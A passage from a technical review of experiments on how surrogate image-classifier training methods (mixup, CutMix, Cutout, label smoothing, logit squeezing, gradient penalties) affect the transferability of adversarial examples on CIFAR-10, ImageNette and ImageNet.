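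The drop in transfer depends on the attack. With AutoAttack at 8/255, examples from the standard surrogate fooled the ResNet50 62.9% of the time and those from the strongest mixup surrogate 33.8%, a gap of 29 points compared with 49 for PGD. The tricks rank the same under both attacks, but AutoAttack did worse than PGD from the standard surrogate and better from the heavily mixed ones. At 16/255 it reached 64.1% from the strongest mixup surrogate, compared with 49.9% for PGD, and 44.4% from the strongest CutMix surrogate, compared with 29.4%. Part of the drop on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from PGD having trouble with the loss surface of a mixed surrogate, in which case that part is not evidence that the surrogate and the target have different weaknesses. On ImageNette the two attacks gave similar numbers.

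### ImageNette and ImageNet

The ImageNette surrogates were trained with each trick only during fine-tuning. The table gives the results against DenseNet121, again the easiest target.

| Surrogate's training | Test accuracy (%) | Untargeted, 8/255 (%) | Untargeted, 16/255 (%) | Targeted, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.74 | 42.7 | 81.4 | 60.3 |
| Mixup, weakest | 97.10 | 22.7 | 53.3 | 25.1 |
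| Mixup, strongest | 97.58 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 3.7 |
| CutMix, weakest | 97.10 | 18.1 | 42.6 | 9.4 |
| CutMix, strongest | 97.73 | 9.3 | 18.3 | 2.5 |
| Cutout, weakest | 96.94 | 40.5 | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| Cutout, strongest | 96.97 | 34.5 | 75.0 | 52.5 |

Fine-tuning with mixup or CutMix was enough to reduce transfer. With a tenth of the images mixed, mixup roughly halved the untargeted success rate at 8/255, and CutMix lowered it slightly more. Cutout again had little effect. At its weakest setting, its success rate was slightly higher than that of standard training in a few cases, such as 50.9% against 49.3% on MobileNetV2 at 16/255, but those differences are smaller than the error bars.

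Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022) had already found the same pattern independently in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*. They trained ResNet18 surrogates on the full ImageNet with Cutout, mixup or CutMix and compared them with a normally trained ResNet18. They attacked nine public models at 16/255, three of them ordinary Inception-type networks and six with some defense against adversarial images. Their attack was a strong one, adding momentum, input diversity and two further gradient adjustments to the basic loop.

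| Surrogate's training | Inception-v3 (%) | Mean of 3 ordinary targets (%) | Mean of 6 defended targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81.7 | 74.5 | 53.4 |
| Cutout | 79.5 | 72.9 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 77.8 | 70.8 | 44.9 |
| CutMix | 74.0 | 66.1 | 44.9 |

The means are calculated from the success rates for the individual targets. The augmented surrogate had a lower success rate than the normally trained one in all 27 comparisons. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the count suggests because they aren't independent: the nine targets all received the same 1,000 adversarial images from each surrogate. Yang and colleagues report no spread over training seeds, so there is real doubt about whether Cutout, with an average loss of 2 points, has any effect. The average losses of 7 points for mixup and 8 for CutMix are harder to attribute to chance.

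These losses are also far smaller than those Zhang and colleagues measured on ImageNette, where even the weakest CutMix setting lowered the success rate against DenseNet121 by 39 points at the same budget. The two studies differ in the number of classes, the surrogate, the targets and the attack, so it isn't possible to say which difference matters most. The attack is a plausible cause. Input diversity and related methods are designed to keep a perturbation from overfitting to the surrogate, so they may offset some of the loss from a badly matched surrogate. An attacker who uses a modern attack should probably expect a loss closer to the smaller figures.

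All the surrogates in these augmentation comparisons are ResNets with 18 or 50 layers, and the mixing follows the original methods, including how they assign labels. The evidence is therefore strong for ResNets and these methods, but whether it extends to transformers or later variants of mixup would be a guess from these experiments alone.

### Effects on similarity and smoothness

Zhang and colleagues measured the gradient similarity between each surrogate and several targets trained the standard way. On CIFAR-10, all three augmentations lowered it, and stronger augmentation generally lowered it further. For the pair they report in most detail, a ResNet18 surrogate and a VGG16 target, the cosine similarity was 0.141 with standard training of the surrogate, 0.103 with Cutout, 0.036 with CutMix and 0.035 with mixup. By the first-order argument, a small step along the mixup surrogate's gradient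 raises the VGG16's loss about a quarter as much as an equal step along the standard surrogate's gradient.

On ImageNette, mixup and CutMix again greatly reduced similarity, but Cutout left it about the same. The explanation offered is that the networks were pretrained, and removing some pixels during fine-tuning isn't enough to make them forget what they have already seen. This is plausible, but it leaves open why 50 epochs of mixup are enough. The reason must be something that mixup changes and Cutout doesn't.

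On CIFAR-10, mixup, CutMix and Cutout mostly made the surrogate less smooth, though the effect did not grow steadily with their strength. On ImageNette, smoothness varied widely between seeds and showed no consistent pattern. On both datasets, transfer from surrogates trained with these augmentations collapsed and similarity fell sharply, so the loss of similarity is a better candidate for the common cause than the change in smoothness.

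Similarity to the target model can't be the only factor that affects transfer. Mixup and CutMix surrogates have almost the same similarity to the standard VGG16, but adversarial examples from the CutMix surrogates transferred to it less often. In untargeted attacks at 8/255, the success rate was 37.6% for CutMix and 49.1% for mixup at the weakest setting, and 15.7% and 27.6% at the strongest.

### Labels and pixels

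Mixup and CutMix, which change the labels, hurt transfer the most, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm more to the changed labels than to the changed pixels. But unlike Cutout, CutMix also fills the hole with part of another image, so the pixels from that image could explain the difference between the two methods.

Yang and colleagues kept the mixed images and replaced only the labels, using ones from an already trained model. CutMix then raised transfer instead of lowering it, so the pixels pasted in from other images can't be harmful in themselves.

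Why would labels matter so much for direction? Write z_k for the surrogate's raw score for class k and p_k for the probability it gives that class. For an image whose true class is y, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓJ = Σ p_k · (∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y), summed over the wrong classes k

Each wrong class k contributes the direction that raises its score relative to the true class, weighted by its probability p_k. Suppose the surrogate is given an image of a cat and assigns 0.8% to dog and 0.2% to truck. The attack direction is then four parts "more dog, less cat" to one part "more truck, less cat". If the probabilities were 8% for dog and 2% for truck, the direction would be the same and the gradient ten times longer. The direction depends only on the score gradients and the relative probabilities of the wrong classes.

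Hard labels don't specify how a model should divide its leftover probability among the wrong classes. The division presumably follows visual resemblance, which may lead two networks trained this way to both rate a cat as more like a dog than a truck. Mixup picks the second image at random, so a cat is blended with a truck as often as with a dog, and the label gives the truck a probability equal to its share of the blend. CutMix goes further, because it assigns the label by area. If the pasted rectangle covers a quarter of the image and shows only a corner of sky from a photograph of an airplane, the label is still 25% airplane. A network trained on such labels may well divide its leftover probability differently from one trained on hard labels. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that Cutout, which provides no information about wrong classes, does little harm.

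Yang and colleagues similarly argue that the standard CutMix label is poor because it records only the two classes in the mixture, and not any resemblance to other classes. This explanation is incomplete. A hard label records only one class, so by the same reasoning adversarial examples from a surrogate trained with hard labels should transfer worse than those from one trained with CutMix labels, but they transfer better.

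Blanking out half of an image's pixels seems to move the data much further from the original distribution than altering one image in ten, yet it reduced transfer less. The distribution-shift hypothesis can explain this only if distance between distributions is measured in a way that gives labels far more weight than pixels. Because the hypothesis doesn't specify a measure of distance, it is compatible with this result but did not predict it.

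### When surrogate and target share an augmentation

The targets described so far all had standard training. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a surrogate transfers better to a target trained with mixup, CutMix or Cutout if it is trained with the same augmentation. They used ResNet18 surrogates and VGG16 targets on CIFAR-10. For each augmentation, they attacked a target trained with it, once from a standard surrogate and once from a surrogate trained the same way as the target.

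| Target's training | Surrogate's training | Gradient similarity | Untargeted success (%) | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Standard | 0.038 | 69.3 | 37.5 |
| Mixup | Mixup | 0.160 | 54.4 | 15.8 |
| CutMix | Standard | 0.056 | 79.5 | 42.4 |
| CutMix | CutMix | 0.064 | 54.6 | 14.2 |
| Cutout | Standard | 0.135 | 76.3 | 38.8 |
| Cutout | Cutout | 0.140 | 79.1 | 32.9 |

The mixup rows are surprising because the surrogate whose gradients better match the target's at the original image transfers worse. The gradient similarity between the mixup surrogate and the mixup target is 0.160, which is four times the similarity between the standard surrogate and that target, and higher than the similarity between two standard models. Yet the mixup surrogate fools the target 15 points less often than the standard surrogate does in untargeted attacks, and less than half as often in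 targeted ones.

For CutMix, matching the recipe barely raised similarity, and the matched surrogate did 25 points worse. Cutout was the partial exception. Similarity hardly changed, untargeted success rose by 3 points, and targeted success fell by 6.

If some targets were trained with mixup and the rest with standard training, the mixup surrogate would have the higher average cosine once about 46% of the targets used mixup. Its success rate, however, would always be lower than the standard surrogate's, even if every target used mixup. So, at least for these models, an attacker shouldn't copy ordinary mixup or CutMix training, even if most deployed classifiers use it.

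The standard surrogate also does better on similarity against a wider mix of targets. Its cosine similarity, averaged over six kinds of target (standard, Cutout, CutMix, mixup, label-smoothed and adversarially trained), is 0.086, compared with 0.074 for the Cutout surrogate, 0.051 for mixup and 0.035 for CutMix. Zhang and colleagues use a score that adds one for each target where a surrogate beats the standard one and subtracts one for each where it falls short. The averages are a better guide, because the score treats a shortfall of 0.001 the same as one of 0.106, but both measures favor standard training, as the paper's second hypothesis predicts.

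The similarity explanation still works well in the case it was designed for, where the target has standard training and the surrogates vary, since the surrogates with the lowest cosines transfer worst. It fails when the target changes. The standard surrogate's similarity to the mixup target is barely above chance, yet it fools that target 69.3% of the time. At 8/255, the same surrogate fools a standard VGG16, with which its similarity is 0.141, 71.4% of the time. Some of this reflects the targets, since a mixup-trained network may be easier to push over a class boundary. Comparing two surrogates on the same target, as in the mixup rows, can separate that effect from alignment, which comparing targets cannot do.

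The mixup surrogate should have a fourfold advantage near the original image, but it is well behind by the end of the attack. Roughness is the explanation that best fits the theory. Mixup mostly made the surrogate rougher on CIFAR-10, so its attack direction may stay well aligned only over a short distance. The AutoAttack results suggest that PGD may also handle the loss surface of mixed surrogates poorly and produce weak adversarial images from them whatever the target. These could be the same problem. Attacking a mixup target with a surrogate trained with both mixup and a gradient penalty would directly test the role of roughness, since the penalty would smooth the surrogate while mixup kept the gradients aligned.

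Matching the target's training recipe does improve transfer when that recipe is adversarial training. In the same experiment, attacks from a standard surrogate fooled a VGG16 adversarially trained with a very small budget (0.01) 51.3% of the time, and attacks from an adversarially trained surrogate fooled it 77.0% of the time. With a budget of 0.05, the rates were 22.5% and 69.6%. In December 2025, *Defense That Attacks* reported that, at 16/255 over many pairs of models, adversarially trained targets also tend to block attacks from standard surrogates but are fragile against attacks from other adversarially trained models. In the ResNet18 and VGG16 measurements, matching by adversarial training raised the cosine only from 0.131 to 0.178, a much smaller gain than mixup's, yet transfer rose by 26 points or more, whereas with mixup it fell by 15. The obvious difference between the two kinds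 of surrogate is that adversarial training makes a network smoother, while mixup, on CIFAR-10 at least, mostly makes it rougher.

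## Experiments on label smoothing and softened outputs

Label smoothing changes only the labels, so it directly tests whether changing them harms transfer. It makes surrogates smoother on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, which should help the attacker, but their adversarial examples transfer far worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra smoothness to smaller gradients during training. If smaller gradients were the only effect, transfer would stay the same, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

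### The gradient, class by class

The gradient formula in the discussion of mixup and CutMix assumed a hard label. For any label, let q_k be the probability that it gives class k, with p_k and z_k the surrogate's probability and raw score (logit) as before. The cross-entropy loss is J = −Σ q_k·log p_k. Raising z_k slightly raises log p_k at a rate of 1 − p_k and lowers the logarithm of every other probability at a rate of p_k. The label's probabilities sum to 1, so the loss changes at a rate of p_k − q_k. By the chain rule,

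∇ₓJ = Σ (p_k − q_k) · ∇ₓz_k, summed over all classes

To raise the loss, an attacker pushes up the score of every class whose coefficient p_k − q_k is positive and pushes down the rest. With a hard label, the coefficient is p_y − 1 for the true class and p_k for each wrong class.

With ten classes and smoothing of 0.1, the training label for a picture of a cat is 0.9 for cat and 0.011 for each other class. The attacker can compute the loss with the hard label or the smoothed one. The table gives the coefficients for three possible outputs of the surrogate.

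| Surrogate's output | Attacker's label | Cat | Dog | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 0.90, all others 0.011 | Hard | −0.100 | +0.011 | +0.011 |
| | Smoothed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat 0.89, dog 0.020, others 0.011 | Hard | −0.110 | +0.020 | +0.011 |
| | Smoothed | −0.010 | +0.009 | +0.0001 |
| Cat 0.92, dog 0.015, others 0.008 | Hard | −0.080 | +0.015 | +0.008 |
| | Smoothed | +0.020 | +0.004 | −0.003 |

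The smoothed label is a poor choice for the attacker. If the surrogate has fitted that label exactly, the gradient is zero. If the surrogate is slightly overconfident, the first step raises the cat score instead of lowering it. The hard label always lowers the cat score, and the standard PGD loop uses it.

When the attack uses the hard label, label smoothing makes the coefficients on the class scores larger. A standard surrogate that gives the cat a probability of 0.9999 has a coefficient of −0.0001 on the cat score, compared with −0.1 for the smoothed surrogate. Any shrinkage of the input gradient must therefore come from the score gradients ∇ₓz_k, and it doesn't affect PGD, which discards the gradient's magnitude.

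Numerical precision is a possible exception, because a very small gradient can be lost to rounding. But this is a greater risk for the standard surrogate. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 3 parts in 100 million of 1 rounds to exactly 1. The coefficient of the true class, cat, then becomes zero, and the attack loses the part of its direction that lowers the cat score. A surrogate that has fitted a label smoothed by 0.1 has a gap of only ln(0.9/0.011), or about 4.4, between the cat score and the others, which is far too small for this to happen. So if smoothing lowers transfer, it must do so by changing the direction of the gradient.

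### The drop in transfer

The table gives success rates for PGD from the smoothed surrogates, which have the same architectures as in the augmentation experiments.

| Target | Attack | Standard (%) | Smoothing 0.1 (%) | Smoothing 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | Untargeted, 4/255 | 54.3 | 33.4 | 32.8 |
| | Untargeted, 8/255 | 79.9 | 47.5 | 50.7 |
| | Untargeted, 16/255 | 92.8 | 59.9 | 65.3 |
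| | Targeted, 16/255 | 55.7 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| DenseNet121, ImageNette | Untargeted, 4/255 | 17.5 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| | Untargeted, 8/255 | 42.7 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| | Untargeted, 16/255 | 81.4 | 35.5 | 23.1 |
| | Targeted, 16/255 | 60.3 | 6.3 | 3.7 |

On CIFAR-10, label smoothing of 0.1, a common amount, lowers transfer success by 32 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255, about as much as CutMix does when it mixes one training image in ten. The surrogate's test accuracy barely changed (94.4% without smoothing, 94.8% at 0.1 and 94.4% at 0.5). On ImageNette, smoothing of 0.5 gave 98.0% accuracy, the highest that Zhang and colleagues list for any surrogate, but some of the worst transfer. The accuracies come from one seed.

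Stronger label smoothing doesn't always reduce transfer more. On all four CIFAR-10 targets, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 slightly lowered untargeted success at 4/255 but increased it at 8/255 and 16/255. This is suggestive at best, because the differences are at most about 5 points, some lie within the error bars, and the four targets received images from the same surrogates. Still, the theory would predict this pattern if the extra label smoothing made the surrogate smoother without making its gradients much less similar to the target's, because smoothness should matter more at larger perturbation budgets. On ImageNette, the stronger label smoothing was worse at every budget.

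Label smoothing did change the direction of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of a ResNet18 surrogate and a standard VGG16 target was 0.141 when the surrogate had standard training and 0.047 when it was trained with label smoothing. The gradients were computed at the original images and labels, so the low value isn't an artifact of measuring with a smoothed label, which would leave only the fitting errors from the first table in the surrogate's gradient. Averaged over the six kinds of target measured, the smoothed surrogate's similarity was about 0.033, slightly below even CutMix's 0.035.

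Training the surrogate the same way as the target doesn't help here either. When the VGG16 target was itself trained with label smoothing, adversarial examples from a standard surrogate fooled it 72.3% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those from a smoothed surrogate. In targeted attacks, the rates were 34.6% and 11.9%. The smoothed surrogate's gradients were more similar to the target's, but both similarities were tiny, at 0.022 for the smoothed surrogate and 0.014 for the standard one.

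Smoothing may change the gradient's direction because it gives the score gap a finite training target. Hard labels always reward a larger gap between the cat score and the others, so pictures with more cat-like features presumably end up with larger gaps. Smoothing by 0.1 sets the target at 4.4 for every cat picture and penalizes any larger gap. If the surrogate comes close to that target, its gap hardly varies between cat pictures, and there is little to make it slope along the features that other networks also use to recognize cats. Much of the remaining slope would be peculiar to the surrogate. This conjecture would explain why a target model trained with smoothing can be easy to fool even when its gradients at the original image don't resemble those of other networks. Its loss would only need to start rising along shared features once the image has moved some distance.

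### Smaller curvature and straighter paths

The smoothness that label smoothing provides may also matter less than it appears to, because the Hessian eigenvalue that measures it depends on the scale of the loss. Suppose a surrogate has a gradient of length 1 and a largest eigenvalue of 4. Halving its loss gives a gradient of length 0.5 and an eigenvalue of 2. The surrogate is now twice as smooth by this measure, but the distance over which its gradient stays roughly valid (the gradient's length divided by the eigenvalue) is still 0.25, and PGD produces exactly the same images.

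If label smoothing gets its smoothness from smaller gradients, some of that smoothness is a change of scale that can't help PGD. Dividing the eigenvalue by the gradient's length would separate this effect from a real gain in smoothness, since rescaling the loss doesn't change the ratio. Without that ratio, it is unclear how much straighter the attack's path is on a label-smoothed surrogate. The low success rates may therefore reflect a large loss of similarity and only a small real gain in smoothness.

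### Attacking the scores directly

An attacker can't undo the surrogate's training, short of retraining it, but can choose which loss to raise. All the common choices combine the same score gradients with different weights:

- Cross-entropy with the hard label weights each wrong class by its probability.
- A margin loss, often called the Carlini-Wagner or CW loss, uses only the likeliest wrong class k and follows ∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y.
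- A targeted logit loss raises the score of the chosen class t and follows ∇ₓz_t alone.

Changing the attack's loss can correct bad weights on the score gradients, but not bad score gradients themselves. Smoothing clearly affects the weights in an untargeted attack. In the first row of the coefficient table, the attack on the smoothed surrogate pushes equally towards nine wrong classes, whereas a standard surrogate may give most of its leftover probability to "dog". The margin loss would concentrate the push on one class again.

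Targeted attacks suggest that smoothing reduces transfer mainly by making the surrogate's score gradients point in less transferable directions, rather than by changing the weights the attack gives them. Suppose the attacker wants a cat classified as a truck. On a standard surrogate that gives the cat a probability of 0.9999, the first step raises the truck score and lowers the cat score with weights of almost exactly 1 each. On the smoothed surrogate, the weights are 0.989 for truck, 0.9 for cat and 0.011 for each of the other eight classes. The two attacks therefore start by combining the score gradients in nearly the same way, yet smoothing by 0.1 cut targeted success against the ResNet50 at 8/255 from 39.4% to 9.9%, a steeper proportional fall than in the untargeted attack. This argument isn't conclusive, because the weights diverge in later steps as the probabilities change.

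Zhang and colleagues varied the attack but not, in isolation, its loss. With AutoAttack, the smoothed CIFAR-10 surrogates came closer to the standard one:

| Attack on the ResNet50 target, CIFAR-10 | Standard (%) | Smoothing 0.1 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 79.9 | 47.5 | 32.4 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 8.6 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 92.8 | 59.9 | 32.9 |
| AutoAttack, 16/255 | 83.2 | 76.1 | 7.1 |

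At 8/255, the gap narrows mostly because AutoAttack does worse than PGD on the standard surrogate. At 16/255, it narrows mostly because the smoothed surrogate gains 16 points. The error bars under AutoAttack are wide, up to 9.4 points in these cells. An attacker who could choose both the attack and the surrogate would still do best with PGD on a standard surrogate.

The improvement more likely comes from the adaptive step size and larger number of rounds in AutoAttack's first attack than from its loss built from score differences. In its standard form, AutoAttack begins with a cross-entropy attack and tries its other components only on images where that attack fails, which are few when the surrogate is undefended. On ImageNette, AutoAttack recovered none of the lost transfer. At 16/255 against DenseNet121, adversarial examples from the surrogate smoothed by 0.1 succeeded 32.8% of the time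 with AutoAttack and 35.5% with PGD, while those from the standard surrogate stayed above 80% with both.

Yang and colleagues used a logit-based loss and 200 rounds for their targeted attacks, following earlier work that had found this combination effective. They didn't compare it with cross-entropy, and they trained their surrogates on teacher labels rather than uniformly smoothed ones, so we can't tell from their results whether a logit loss recovers the transfer lost to label smoothing. Testing this would take little work because Zhang and colleagues have released their code and models, and only a new attack on the existing surrogates is needed. Based on the arithmetic for targeted attacks, a logit loss would probably close little of the gap.

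### Temperature and calibration

Temperature scaling divides every score by a number T before converting the scores to probabilities. It doesn't change which class has the highest score, so it doesn't affect accuracy. Engineers use it to calibrate a classifier, which means adjusting its confidence so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They usually choose the T that fits best on held-out images.

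Dividing by T also divides every score gradient by T, which PGD ignores. What remains is a change in the weights of the wrong classes. Suppose the dog score is one unit higher than the scores of the eight other wrong classes, which are equal. The share of the leftover probability that goes to dog, and so its share of the upward push in an untargeted attack, is e^(1/T) / (e^(1/T) + 8):

| Temperature T | Dog's share of the wrong-class weight |
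|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 14% |

A low temperature makes cross-entropy behave like the margin loss, and a high one weights the wrong classes evenly. With only two classes, temperature would not change the gradient's direction, because there is only one wrong class to weight.

Calibrating a smoothed surrogate usually requires a temperature below 1. If a surrogate trained with smoothing of 0.5 gives the true class a probability of 0.5 on new images but is right 94% of the time, it is badly underconfident. If the nine wrong classes have equal scores, the true class's score is higher than theirs by ln 9, or 2.2. A gap of about 5.0 would match the surrogate's accuracy, so T should be about 0.44. In the dog example, that would raise dog's share from 25% to about 55%. For smoothing of 0.1, T is about 0.86 and the weights hardly change.

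Calibration could therefore correct some of the even spreading that heavy smoothing causes, but it can't change the direction of the score gradients, for the same reason that a logit loss can't. The largest drop in transfer on CIFAR-10 came with mild smoothing, where calibration has little to correct. With a very confident standard surrogate, a temperature above 1 also prevents the rounding problem described earlier.

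### Logit squeezing

Another way to soften a network's outputs is to penalize large scores directly. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, studied this as a cheap substitute for adversarial training. The training objective is

ordinary loss + β·‖z‖

where ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared scores in a training batch and β sets the strength. They wanted networks that resist attack, so most of their evidence concerns defense. The table shows what they and Zhang and colleagues measured.

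| Technique | Transfer from a softened surrogate | Transfer to a softened target | White-box robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Zhang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Logit squeezing | Not tested | Shafahi and colleagues | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Attack on the scores | Only inside AutoAttack | Shafahi and colleagues | Shafahi and colleagues |
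| Temperature scaling | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Shafahi and colleagues estimate the smallest per-pixel change that turns class y into class k as

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖₁

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of all the entries. For a score gap of 4.4, a change of 8/255 is too small to flip the class only if that sum is below about 140. Dividing every score by ten divides both the top and the bottom by ten and leaves the estimate the same, so shrinkage alone doesn't protect a network against a white-box attacker either.

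On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, label smoothing alone made networks slightly less robust, because the gap between the scores for different classes shrank as fast as the gradients did. A network trained with smoothing of 0.2 alone had 0% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3 (of a pixel range of 1). Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the training images raised accuracy under attack to 71%, compared with 93% for an adversarially trained network.

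On CIFAR-10, one network trained with logit squeezing and noise kept 52.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for an adversarially trained network. With 1,000 steps, its accuracy fell to 40.9%, and Shafahi and colleagues concede that it is less robust than the adversarially trained network against attacks that strong.

In the same experiments, the choice of loss mattered to a white-box attacker when smoothing was strong. With smoothing strength α, the true class gets a probability of 1 − α + α/10, so the extreme setting of 0.95 gives it 14.5% and each other class 9.5%. One network trained at that setting had an accuracy of 53.9% under a cross-entropy attack and 40.7% under a margin attack. At a strength of 0.2, the two attacks were about equally effective. This fits the class-by-class formula, because nearly equal probabilities spread the cross-entropy attack over all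 nine wrong classes. All these networks were also trained with noise, and the results are for attacks on the network itself, not transfer.

The smoothed networks were no harder to fool as targets unless noise was added. On MNIST, a smoothed network had 29% accuracy at a strength of 0.2 and 20% at 0.95 on images crafted on a normally trained network. With noise, a smoothed CIFAR-10 network had 71.6% accuracy on images crafted on an adversarially trained network, compared with 63.4% for an adversarially trained target.

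These results don't establish whether logit squeezing makes a better or worse surrogate. A network could satisfy the penalty just by scaling down its last layer, which would act like a higher temperature and leave the direction of the score gradients unchanged. The attack must also fool the surrogate reliably, and it doesn't if the network still classifies half of the altered images correctly after 20 steps. Adding noise may smooth the surrogate, but it also shifts the training images away from the originals, which by the distribution-shift hypothesis should lower gradient similarity. Shafahi and colleagues found that smoothing with noise made the score gradients of different classes within one network more alike. The attack direction is then a small difference between two nearly parallel gradients, and small quirks of the surrogate could easily dominate it.

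## Experiments on gradient penalties and weight decay

Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing change the training data, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette they all made the surrogate's gradients less like the target's. A gradient penalty leaves the images and labels unchanged and instead adds a term to the training loss that grows with the network's sensitivity to small changes in the image. If the distribution-shift hypothesis is right, such a penalty should make the surrogate smoother with little loss of gradient similarity. Weight decay also leaves the data unchanged, but it affects smoothness less directly.

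### The two penalties

Zhang and colleagues tested two penalties on gradients with respect to the image. With J as the ordinary loss and z as the vector of raw class scores, the two training losses for an image x with label y are

input-gradient penalty: J(x, y) + λ·‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖

Jacobian penalty: J(x, y) + λ·‖∇ₓz(x)‖

where λ sets the strength. The Jacobian ∇ₓz is a table with one row per class and one column per pixel value, so it has 30,720 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. The input gradient depends on the label and on how confident the network is. The Jacobian depends on neither.

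The input-gradient penalty is closely related to adversarial training. To first order, the worst input change of length r raises the loss by r‖∇ₓJ‖, so adversarial training with budget r approximately minimizes J + r‖∇ₓJ‖, the penalized loss with λ = r. The earlier derivation of adversarial training as a curvature penalty assumed that the training image is at a local minimum of the loss, where this first-order term vanishes. On CIFAR-10, the reported surrogate used λ = 0.5, which corresponds to adversarial training with a budget of about 0.5 if both use the same pixel scale. Zhang and colleagues also found that surrogates trained with either penalty or with adversarial training had gradients unusually similar to one another's.

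### Differentiating twice

Training needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights, and the penalty already contains a derivative. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun introduced a method for this in 1992, called double backpropagation:

1. Run the image forward through the network and compute J.
2. Backpropagate from J to the pixels to get the gradient g, and record every operation along the way.
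3. Compute ‖g‖ and add λ‖g‖ to J.
4. Backpropagate from this sum to the weights, through the recorded operations of both earlier passes.

By the chain rule, step 4 multiplies the vector g/‖g‖ by a matrix that describes how each entry of g changes with each weight. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, that matrix has 3,072 rows and about 11 million columns, or about 34 billion entries. Backpropagation computes the product without building the matrix, and libraries such as PyTorch do this automatically.

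An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. The gradient penalty adds a backward pass to the pixels, and the final backward pass must then go back through both the forward pass and the added one. A step therefore needs roughly two to three times the computation, plus memory to record the added pass. Adversarial training takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues used ten attack steps per batch on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNette, each with its own forward and backward pass, so a training step took about eleven times the usual computation on CIFAR-10 and six times on ImageNette.

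Computing the exact Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or ten for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for the full ImageNet. A common shortcut is to draw a random vector v with one normally distributed entry per class and backpropagate from the single number v·z. On average, the squared length of the resulting gradient equals that of the Jacobian, so one pass gives a noisy but usable estimate.

### Does a small gradient imply low curvature?

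The case for a penalized surrogate is that it should be smoother. Penalizing the Hessian directly would be too expensive, so Zhang and colleagues argue that a small gradient implies a small largest eigenvalue σ. Their chain is

σ ≤ ‖H‖ ≈ ‖g·gᵀ‖ ≤ ‖g‖²

where H is the Hessian, g·gᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ, and a matrix's length is again the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first step holds for any Hessian, and the last holds with equality. The approximation in the middle is the weak point. For cross-entropy with a hard label, the exact relation is

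H = g·gᵀ − (∇ₓ²p_y) / p_y

where p_y is the probability of the true class. The approximation drops the second term. That term cancels on average if the label is drawn at random from the network's own probabilities, but training always uses the true label.

A network with two classes shows how much this matters. Let u be the probability of the wrong class and s the length of the gradient of the score gap between the classes. Suppose the scores are linear in the pixels near the image. Then ‖g‖ = u·s and σ = u(1 − u)·s². With s = 1:

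| Probability of the wrong class | Supposed ceiling on curvature, ‖g‖² | Actual curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 |

The claimed upper bound fails whenever the network classifies an image correctly, and it fails by a larger factor the more confident the network is. Both penalized CIFAR-10 surrogates classified 100% of their training images correctly, so the argument is weakest on those images.

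There is a better argument for the Jacobian penalty. The scores of a ReLU network such as a ResNet are piecewise linear in the pixels: they are linear within small regions, with kinks where the regions meet. Within a region, all the curvature of the loss comes from converting scores into probabilities, and a direct calculation gives

σ ≤ ½‖∇ₓz‖²

with no approximation. A small Jacobian therefore does guarantee low curvature, at least away from the kinks.

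The input-gradient penalty has no such guarantee. In the two-class example, the gradient stays roughly valid over a distance of ‖g‖/σ = 1/((1 − u)·s). For a confident network this is about 1/s, so only a smaller s makes it longer. But the network can also shrink ‖g‖ = u·s by becoming more confident, which lowers the measured curvature without lengthening this distance. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss gradient vanishes as the Jacobian does, but the loss gradient can also vanish when the Jacobian does not. If u is the total probability of all the wrong classes, the loss gradient is at most √2·u times as long as the Jacobian, so at u = 0.001 it is at most 0.14% as long, however steep the scores are.

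Measurements partly fill the gaps in the theory. Both penalties made the surrogate smoother on both datasets, and stronger penalties generally made it smoother. However, the smoothness measure uses the Hessian at a single image, which doesn't capture nearby kinks, where the gradient can change direction abruptly. A small Jacobian limits the size of such a change, because the slopes on both sides of the kink are small, but it doesn't limit the angle.

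### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives success rates for PGD from ResNet18 surrogates against targets with standard training.

| Target | Attack | Standard (%) | Input-gradient penalty (%) | Jacobian penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Untargeted, 4/255 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 74.2 |
| | Untargeted, 8/255 | 79.9 | 96.0 | 94.1 |
| | Untargeted, 16/255 | 92.8 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| | Targeted, 8/255 | 39.4 | 70.8 | 75.2 |
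| DenseNet121 | Untargeted, 4/255 | 70.7 | 63.7 | 84.1 |
| | Untargeted, 8/255 | 93.0 | 96.9 | 97.7 |
| | Untargeted, 16/255 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| | Targeted, 4/255 | 34.9 | 28.8 | 54.0 |

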